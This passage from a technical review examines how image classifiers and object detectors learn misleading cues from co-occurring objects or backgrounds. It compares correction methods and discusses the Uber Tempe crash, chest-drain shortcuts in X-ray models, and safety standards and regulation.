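Counterfactual distillation also retrained only the output layer in these experiments. Both methods therefore used the same features, and the difference between 52.1% and 94.5% on the squares must come from what the output layer was trained on. Delzer and Bender suggest that retraining the output layer did badly on the squares because a network may separate such simple features best in its earlier layers. The success of counterfactual distillation counts against this explanation, since it shows that the last layer's features were good enough. The original network was in condition (b) and lacked suitable examples.

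Group DRO had a different disadvantage. Researchers normally use it to train a network from the start, but Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that already fitted their training images almost perfectly, so there was little loss left to redistribute between groups. They used strong regularisation to reduce this problem, and group DRO still improved the average on every dataset.

The methods also differed in how much computation they needed. Retraining the output layer took a few passes through the data. Projection took at most 25 passes, usually one or two minutes. The response penalty took more than 200 passes in some cases, and each pass was 10% to 100% slower than a normal one. Group DRO often needed several hundred passes and sometimes more than a thousand, but it never took more than two hours. Counterfactual distillation needed the most computation because of the image generation.

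Each dataset had only one starting network, so the scores don't show how much of the difference between methods is due to chance. Bender also helped develop counterfactual distillation, so a comparison by an independent team would be useful.

### Rebalancing and feature separation together

In February 2026, Müller and Berens made a more even comparison in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* by giving the data change and the model changes the same outside information, a label for the misleading cue on every training image. They also tested the two kinds of correction together.

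The experiments used three tasks, each with a misleading cue that agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. In handwritten digits, the network had to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the cue was the thickness of the writing. In chest X-rays, it had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the cue was the patient's sex. In eye scans, it had to detect drusen (deposits under the retina), and the cue was an artificial filter that removed some of the fine detail.

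For the data change, Müller and Berens drew images from the rare groups more often so that all groups were equally common. For the model changes, they had the network reduce each image to four numbers, two for predicting the label and two for predicting the cue, and penalised any dependence between the two pairs. One version measured dependence by distance correlation, which is zero only if the pairs are independent. Another trained an additional network to estimate the pairs' mutual information, or how much one pair reveals about the other.

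The table shows results on test sets with the correlation reversed, so the cue pointed to the wrong answer in 95% of the images. The score is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the network ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. Random guessing would score 50%. The last column shows the training time for the chest X-rays.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans | Minutes (X-rays) |
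|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88 | 46 | 74 | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 | 2 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 | 3 |
| Mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 | 52 |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 97 | 23 |

Müller and Berens conclude that the best methods change both the data and the model, and that rebalancing with distance correlation is the most consistent. Most of the evidence that this combination beats rebalancing alone comes from the eye scans, where adding distance correlation raised the score from 90% to 98% and made it vary much less between runs. On chest X-rays, the only task with a naturally occurring medical confounder, the difference was one point, while scores varied by four or five points between runs. When the test X-rays had no correlation between sex and disease, both methods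 scored 88%, compared with 79% for standard training.

Distance correlation alone hardly helped on the chest X-rays. A likely reason is that the correct answers for sex and disease are dependent in the biased training data. If the two match in 95% of the images, a network that identifies both perfectly will give answers with a correlation of 0.9 and be penalized for it. Rebalancing removes this conflict by making the correct answers independent. This can't be the whole explanation, because the mutual information penalty conflicts with the correct answers in the same way, yet it reached 85% without rebalancing.

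Other combinations were worse than rebalancing alone. Müller and Berens also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns features from which a second classifier cannot predict the cue. On the reversed chest X-rays, adversarial training scored 64% by itself and 72% with rebalancing, compared with 84% for rebalancing alone.

The clearest advantage of separating the features is in the network's internal representation. Müller and Berens tried to predict the patient's sex from the two numbers meant to encode the disease, using a simple classifier that compares each image with its nearest neighbours. It was right 85% of the time after standard training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation; chance would be 50%. On the digits, rebalancing did not reduce this leakage, though it raised the score on reversed data from 88% to 97%. A data change can therefore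 correct a network's decisions while leaving the two features mixed in its representation, which would matter to anyone who reuses that representation for another task.

Separation can be fast. Rebalancing with distance correlation took 3 minutes on the chest X-rays, which was less than standard training takes, because the network needed fewer passes through the data. Estimating mutual information took 52 minutes on the X-rays and more than eight hours on the digits.

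### When correcting one cue strengthens another

A dumbbell may appear with both an arm and a bench, and correcting for one can leave the network relying on the other. Li, Evtimov and colleagues studied this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) using UrbanCars, the composite images on which Sarridis and colleagues later tested CLIP-type models. The network has to classify the car in each image as a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck, and both the background and a companion object can mislead it.

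In the training set, the background matches the type of car in 95% of images. The companion object also matches in 95%, independently of the background. Within each class, both match in 90.25% of images, exactly one clashes in 9.5%, and both clash in 0.25%. Li, Evtimov and colleagues measured how much accuracy drops, relative to the usual mix of images, when only the background clashes, when only the companion object clashes, and when both clash. Worst-group accuracy would mainly reflect the images in which both clash, so it would not show which cue the network relies on.

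One study tested a wide range of corrections, including altered training images, subsampling, group DRO and retraining the output layer. Many of these reduced the network's reliance on one cue but increased its reliance on another. Methods that had to infer the cues, rather than being given them, also did poorly.

Gradient starvation may explain why this happens. A classifier that used only the background and the companion, and combined them in the statistically best way, would give the companion a weight of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. Because the two cues are independent within each class, this weight doesn't depend on whether the background is informative, so balancing the backgrounds should leave it unchanged. If the weight rises in a real network, the background was probably keeping the network from fully learning the companion cue before balancing.

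Balancing both cues at once avoids this but leaves much less data. If the classes are the same size, subsampling to balance only the backgrounds keeps 10% of the images, while subsampling to balance all eight groups keeps 1%.

The same team found a second problem of this kind in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every validation photograph, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, partly because the network classified many other objects as cartons. They also tested a ResNet-50 trained on images repainted in different textures, a data change meant to reduce reliance on texture. The watermark increased that network's accuracy on cartons by 52 percentage points, compared with 40 for the standard network, which suggests stronger reliance on the watermark.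 But its overall accuracy fell by only 17.3 points, compared with 26.7, which suggests weaker reliance. Whether a data change appears to have replaced one cue with another can therefore depend on the measure.

Li and colleagues' own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, combines a data change with a model change. It alters the training images in a different way for each known cue and uses several output layers instead of one. It doesn't need a label for each image, but someone has to know which kinds of cue to expect. Li and colleagues report that it reduced reliance on several cues together without increasing reliance on any one of them.

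The later test by Sarridis and colleagues compared pretrained models and not corrections, so it leaves open whether newer corrections avoid the problem.

Datasets built to have one misleading cue can contain others. In their tissue images, Delzer and Bender found a black bar across some pictures from one hospital. In the version with two rare groups, the bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so it was another, unplanned misleading cue. In their blond-hair task, background colour also seemed to correlate with the label. Neither cue had group labels, so the team could not check whether any of the five corrections had made the networks rely on it more.

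### Why the rankings conflict

The number of exceptions affects every method, but not equally. Retraining the output layer worked much better on Waterbirds than on Delzer and Bender's squares. Waterbirds has more exceptions, though ImageNet pretraining also helped there. Making new exceptions, as counterfactual distillation does, is most useful when the existing ones are too few or the network has memorised them.

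Two of the teams varied the strength of the correlation. Singh and colleagues kept the number of training images of each object fixed and changed the share that showed it without its companion. All methods improved as that share grew, but their own methods beat standard training by more at 5% than at 25%. Müller and Berens found that no correction helped substantially on the digits until the cue agreed with the label in more than 85% of the images. At 98%, the best methods improved the score on reversed data by 25 to 30 points. On the chest X-rays, several methods already helped at between 70% and 85%. All corrections can therefore look unnecessary on a benchmark with a mild correlation, while a benchmark with an extreme one favours the methods that need the fewest images that break the correlation.

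The ranking of the methods also depends on access to group labels. Four of the five methods in Delzer and Bender's comparison need these labels, so the team repeated the experiments with labels inferred from the network's behaviour. They made a heat map of the features the network had used for each image, grouped similar maps, and checked by eye in which groups the network had relied on the misleading cue. This worked well for the squares but gave no usable labels for four of the nine datasets. On the smiling task with two rare groups, only 20% of the images the procedure assigned to one rare group belonged there.

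With inferred group labels, the response penalty's result on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Counterfactual distillation stayed at 83.9% because it doesn't use group labels, although its teacher still has to recognise the true class reliably. A hospital's choice of method might therefore depend on whether it has good records of which machine took each image.

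Validation data can mislead researchers even when the labels are correct. With two validation images in a rare group, a single mistake changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points. Methods with many settings are most affected, because the more versions a team tries, the more likely one is to get both images right by luck. On the follicles, where the validation groups were larger but still small, Delzer and Bender chose a version of the projection method that scored 76.6% on the test set, the lowest of the five corrections. A version that differed only in how it estimated the cue's direction would have scored 81.1% and come third. On the blond-hair task with one rare group, validation accuracy was highest with projection after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest with projection after a middle layer.

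Other teams avoided the problem in ways that may not be available in practice. Li and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on a validation set with no correlations to decide when to stop training on UrbanCars. Someone who could collect such a set could also use it to retrain the output layer.

Many of the leading methods change both the data and the model, so ranking the methods can't show which kind of change is better. A more informative design tests each change with and without the other. Kim and colleagues did this for split features and example weights, and found that neither helped much without the other. Müller and Berens did it for rebalancing and feature separation. On the chest X-rays, rebalancing alone gave almost all of the improvement, while on the eye scans each helped by itself and the two together worked better than either alone. Delzer and Bender's results could be extended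 in the same way by training group DRO, or a network with a response penalty, on the images that counterfactual distillation had added.

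## Consequences for driving, medical imaging and other perception systems

A network that merges two related objects can miss one when the other is absent, or report it when only the other is in view. How much harm each error does depends on how the output is used. If a car's software misses a pedestrian, the car may not brake. If it reports a pedestrian where there is only a parked bicycle, the car may brake unnecessarily, which is dangerous mainly when another vehicle is close behind. In a hospital that uses software to sort X-rays by urgency, a missed collapsed lung can leave an untreated patient at the back of the queue. A false report mostly wastes a radiologist's time, unless someone treats the patient without checking the image.

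Designers who expect many false alarms may delay a system's response to every alarm, which leaves less time to respond to real ones. Uber built such a delay into the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

### Objects on unfamiliar backgrounds

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) measured how often object detectors miss things when the surroundings change. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. The team tested Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them; YOLO26M, which detects objects in one fast pass; and three transformers, Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE.

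To put a number on how well an object fits a scene, they ran a separate detector over about 1.8 million photographs from Places365, a collection sorted into 365 kinds of scene. For an object o and a scene p, their co-occurrence score is

NPMI(o, p) = log[P(o, p) / (P(o) P(p))] / (−log P(o, p))

where P(o, p) is the share of all the photographs that show scene p and contain o, and P(o) and P(p) are the shares for the object and the scene separately. The score is 1 if the two never appear apart, 0 if they appear together as often as chance would give, and −1 if they never appear together. If gyms made up 1% of the photographs, dumbbells appeared in 1%, and 0.8% showed dumbbells in a gym, the score would be 0.91. In the real data, pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

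For the main test, the team took 1,079 COCO photographs with one labelled object each, cut out the object and pasted it onto 30 natural backgrounds that covered the range of scores. The table compares each detector's results on the original photographs with its results on the new backgrounds. The last column gives average precision on the new backgrounds as a share of that on the originals.

| Detector | Missed objects | False reports | All predictions | Average precision kept |
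|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% | 81% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | −31% | 87% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | −36% | 93% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | −43% | 78% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% | 89% |

Much of this doesn't show up in average precision, the usual measure of a detector's performance. Faster R-CNN kept 89% of its average precision while missing more than three times as many objects. But the increases in misses are relative to each detector's misses on the original photographs, so a detector that rarely missed anything can show a large percentage rise from only a few more misses. In a second test on 4,952 photographs, including those with several objects, the team followed one randomly chosen object per image. Misses of these objects rose by 24% to 72%.

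The fall in false reports is less reassuring than it looks, because Zlotnikov and colleagues used only backgrounds in which they could detect no objects, leaving little for a detector to mistake for something else. The benchmark therefore measures how often a detector misses an object shown without its usual companions, but not how often it reports the object when only the companions are present. Measuring that would require photographs of the companions alone.

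The detectors did best on backgrounds with middling compatibility scores. To find out why, the team counted how often a detector produced any box that overlapped the object well, however low its confidence. Compared with the original photographs, this happened 22.5% less often on the least compatible fifth of backgrounds, 3.6% less often on the middle fifth and 9.9% less often on the most compatible fifth. When there was such a box, its average confidence changed by at most 3.3%. Accepting boxes with lower confidence is a common way to catch more objects, but it can't recover an object for which the detector has produced no box.

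The size of the effect depends on how the backgrounds are chosen. When the team sorted them by raw co-occurrence frequency, misses rose by 19% and 23% for two detectors but fell by 2% to 15% for the other three. When the team sorted them by the similarity between the object's name and the scene's name, which is close to sorting at random, misses rose by 40% to 126%. All five detectors made fewer predictions in both cases, so the drop in predictions is a more secure finding than the increase in misses.

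### Unaltered photographs and the limits of pasting

Zlotnikov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ordinary COCO photographs. They used a scene classifier to label each photograph, scored 36,335 objects by their compatibility with those labels, and divided the objects into five equal groups by score. The middle group again gave the best results for every detector. In the least compatible group, average precision was 23% to 35% lower than in the middle group, and misses were 29% to 66% higher. In the most compatible group, average precision was 6% to 14% lower and misses were 8% to 23% higher.

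Pasting can't explain these differences, but objects in unusual scenes may be smaller or partly hidden, and the groups may contain different mixtures of objects. The team suggests that detectors do worse in highly compatible scenes because a pasted object breaks expectations about lighting, size or position, but this doesn't explain the decline in unaltered photographs, which have no pasted objects. Crowding may contribute to that decline, since a typical dining room has many chairs that hide one another.

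Pasted images, by contrast, keep the object the same but introduce errors in shadow, perspective and scale that no real scene contains. The team tried five ways of blending the object into the background, from crude to heavy, and the overall pattern held, though its size varied. They also moved objects to a different place in their own photographs, which gives a rough idea of the effect of editing alone. Misses rose by 16% on average, far less than with new backgrounds.

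Even with perfect pasting, swapping the background would change the whole scene at once, so it couldn't show that a detector has merged two particular objects, such as a dumbbell and an arm. The results also don't show how often a car or a robot would encounter such scenes, or whether a system that sees an object in many successive video frames would recover from missing it in one.

Changing the data by adding altered images to the training set helped somewhat. The team retrained YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training photographs plus about 11,000 altered ones, or 9% more. For five versions of the model, the team made the extra images by replacing the background or by shrinking, enlarging, rotating or moving an object. On 990 ordinary photographs, these versions missed 8.9% to 21.1% fewer objects than a version retrained without the extra images. However, the reported misses per image and average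 precision add up to exactly 1 for every version, so the fall in misses seems to restate a gain of 1.1 to 2.6 points in average precision rather than come from a separate count.

The version trained on swapped backgrounds did only slightly better on them, keeping 38.5% of its average precision compared with 34.6% for the version without extra images. (Both figures are far below the 93% in the table, so the two tests aren't comparable.) Zlotnikov and colleagues also report that this training improved performance on the other kinds of alteration by 11.3 points. But they averaged the trained version over four alterations and the other version over five, including swapped backgrounds, which were by far the hardest. On the same four alterations, the improvement is less than one point.

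### Roads as context for cars

Detectors trained for driving also depend on the background around an object. In *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024) trained several detectors on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, then pasted the vehicles and people from its test images onto random backgrounds. Average precision fell from 67.6% to 44.5% for a standard detector built on ResNet-50, and from 59.6% to 32.8% for YOLOv11.

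One experiment tested which parts of the background mattered, without altering the photographs, by setting the network's early activations to zero wherever the image showed, say, road or sky. Removing the road reduced detections more than removing the sky, particularly for small vehicles. A distant car covers few pixels, so the road around it may supply much of the evidence that it is a car. This is a sensible use of context, as in condition (c), as long as cars stay on roads. It becomes a hazard when a car has rolled onto a verge or a person is walking on a motorway. Zeroing activations is an unnatural change, so the disruption itself may have caused some of the lost detections.

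Training on more varied scenes didn't remove the dependence on background. One detector, ALDI++, had learned from clear and foggy streets so that it would work in both. On a different collection of street photographs, random backgrounds reduced its average precision from 48.0% to 34.0%, while the standard detector fell only from 46.3% to 41.4%. Son and colleagues conclude that ALDI++ had learned background associations from both kinds of street, so adapting a detector to new conditions can give it more context to depend on.

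### What context is good for

Context can help a detector find objects that are hard to see, which is a reason not to respond to these results by removing it altogether. *Context-Aware Feature-Fusion for Co-occurring Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo, 2026) adds two steps to a Faster R-CNN detector. The first lets the detector use features from the other candidate regions when it processes each one, so a clear bicycle can help it identify a blurred shape nearby. The second combines the 32 or 64 most confident regions into a summary of the scene, which the detector uses when it labels each region.

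The method raised average precision on BDD100K, a varied collection of driving images, from 31.0% to 33.0% overall and from 12.1% to 14.7% for small objects. On Cityscapes, it lowered average precision from 36.4% to 35.5% overall and from 12.0% to 11.2% for small objects. The method is also meant to help with partly hidden objects, but the results are broken down by object size, not by how much of each object is visible.

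Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo also measured how closely the detected combinations of objects matched the true ones, and this score rose on both datasets. A high score means that the detector reproduces the usual pairings, but it gives little information about how well the detector finds a person in an unusual place, where the surroundings would be misleading. A fairer test would measure accuracy separately for objects that appear with and without the objects usually found near them.

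Context can also help detect images of things that were not among the training classes. In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) use a slot-based model to find the parts of each image and a classifier to label them. The method records every combination of labels that the training images produced. It then scores how familiar a new image is, using one formula if all its parts get the same label, another if they get a mix of labels already on record, and a third if the mix is new.

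Suppose the classifier labels one part "dog" with a confidence of 0.6 and another part "cat" with 0.5. If the record contains that combination, the familiarity score is

1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.5) = 0.8

If it doesn't, the score is just the higher confidence, 0.6. The image is therefore trusted more only if the combination is familiar.

Dai and colleagues set the threshold so that the method accepted 95% of familiar images. At that threshold, it also accepted 47% of unfamiliar images with one pretrained network and 39% with another, averaged over five test sets. The best earlier methods accepted 49% and 41%. On the hardest set, whose classes closely resemble the training classes, the method accepted more than three-quarters of unfamiliar images. In a smaller test, most of the improvement came from training the slots to reconstruct the image, which cut wrong acceptances from 36.0% to 30.7%. Adding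 the combination scores cut them further, to 28.2%.

Some of the recorded combinations reflect resemblance rather than objects appearing together, because part of a penguin may get the label of a similar-looking bird. Still, the approach shows a safer way to use context. A monitor can treat a person in an unlikely place as a reason to slow down, while a detector that uses context as evidence may discard the person. With error rates this high, a monitor could only supplement other safeguards.

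### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving software was controlling the car, with a human operator at the wheel. The official record supports an explanation other than merging. The crash resembles a case of merging because people and bicycles often appear together, and the software labelled her a bicycle but never a pedestrian.

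The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what the software did. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
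| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in good time. The changing labels did so much damage because Uber's engineers had designed the software to stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever its label changed. At each new label, the software therefore ignored her steady movement across the road up to that point. It treated "other" objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. As a result, it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before impact.

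The software also assigned likely destinations to objects according to their type, but it assigned none to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use such a person's measured speed to predict that they would cross, if it kept labelling them a pedestrian. The NTSB links the missing pedestrian label to the absence of a crosswalk, and writes that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but it doesn't explain how a rule about destinations would have affected the label.

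If nearly all the pedestrians in the training data were at crosswalks, or nearly all the people with bicycles were riding them, the classifier might have learned those associations and done badly on someone pushing a bicycle elsewhere. This is speculation, because the NTSB's account of the crash is based on the designed rules. Testing it would require showing the same classifier people with and without bicycles, both at crosswalks and away from them. Merging the concepts of person and bicycle would also not explain why the software spent more than a second switching between "vehicle" and "other".

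A precaution against false alarms made the outcome worse. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber was concerned that the software would make extreme manoeuvres for hazards that didn't exist, so it had programmed the software to hold back braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. The software would then brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

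The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

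Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and removed the one-second delay. It then ran a September 2018 version on the sensor data from the crash. According to Uber, the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version included other changes, so the simulation doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

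### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Medical imaging has a clearer example of a network learning to recognise something that often appears with its target. In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube (a chest drain) to let the air out. The drain shows up on later X-rays, so a network can learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

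In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) studied a network trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays. About 80% of the test images with a collapsed lung also showed a drain. On the ranking measure that Müller and Berens used, the network scored 87% overall, 94% for collapsed lungs with a drain and 77% for those without.

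The network ranked an X-ray of an untreated collapsed lung below one without a collapsed lung 23% of the time. It did worst on these untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis, but the overall score doesn't show this because most of the positive cases were patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

Doctors are more likely to drain a large collapse, which is also easier to see, so some of the gap may arise because the untreated cases are harder for any reader. Comparing collapses of similar size would help separate the two explanations. X-rays that show a drain but no collapsed lung would test for the opposite error. Hospitals have such images because doctors also use drains to remove fluid and may leave them in after the lung has re-expanded.

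More data from the same kind of source wouldn't fix this. A second hospital's X-rays would contain the same link if its doctors also inserted drains before taking most of the images. Compton and colleagues found with other chest X-rays that data from a second hospital can even add a new misleading cue. The missing group is patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, and finding it requires someone who knows how hospitals treat the condition.

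### What safety engineering adds

Besides correcting a network, engineers can make a system safer by looking for the scenes in which the network fails and by limiting the harm when it does.

Testing has to deliberately include rare combinations. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times, but repeated drives mostly cover the same common cases. To be 95% confident that a detector misses fewer than 1% of people pushing bicycles away from crossings, engineers need to test it on about 300 such scenes without a miss, because a detector with a 1% miss rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. If one scene in 10,000 is like this, collecting 300 through random driving would take about 3 million scenes. Staging them on a test track is much quicker, but engineers can only stage combinations they have thought of.

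Independent sensors can catch what one network misses. If a camera system and a radar system each miss 1% of pedestrians, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1 pedestrian in 10,000. If both rely on networks trained on the same streets, they may fail in the same unusual scenes, and the second system will then catch far fewer of the pedestrians the first one misses.

Having several sensors isn't enough if the software mishandles their detections, as happened in the Tempe car with its radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The car, a Volvo, also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which could have served as a separate check. But these systems switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Uber later changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo systems could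 stay on, and the NTSB concluded that this added a layer of protection.

Monitoring after release matters because no list of test scenes is complete. Warning signs include an object whose label keeps changing, conflicting sensor readings, and a human overriding the system. Every few months, hospital staff could compare the network's misses among patients with and without drains.

ISO 21448, a standard published in 2022, applies this kind of reasoning to road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design or abilities fall short, as when a detector works as trained and still misses a pedestrian. Manufacturers following it look for the conditions that trigger such failures, test known and previously unknown scenarios, and keep watching for new ones once the vehicles are on the road. The standard doesn't prescribe a test for merged concepts, so engineers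 have to identify companion objects as possible triggers themselves.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and consider the setting in which people will use the system. A dataset of collapsed lungs in which 80% of the patients already have drains would be hard to defend as representative for a tool meant to find untreated cases.

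These data rules don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally scheduled them to start in August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them until August 2028. The Act mostly doesn't apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through separate vehicle-approval laws. Lawmakers only have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws.

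A network can still merge related objects when its training data is representative, because a representative sample of gym photographs would show dumbbells without an arm holding them only as rarely as they appear in real gyms. A developer may therefore need to collect extra examples of the rare cases.
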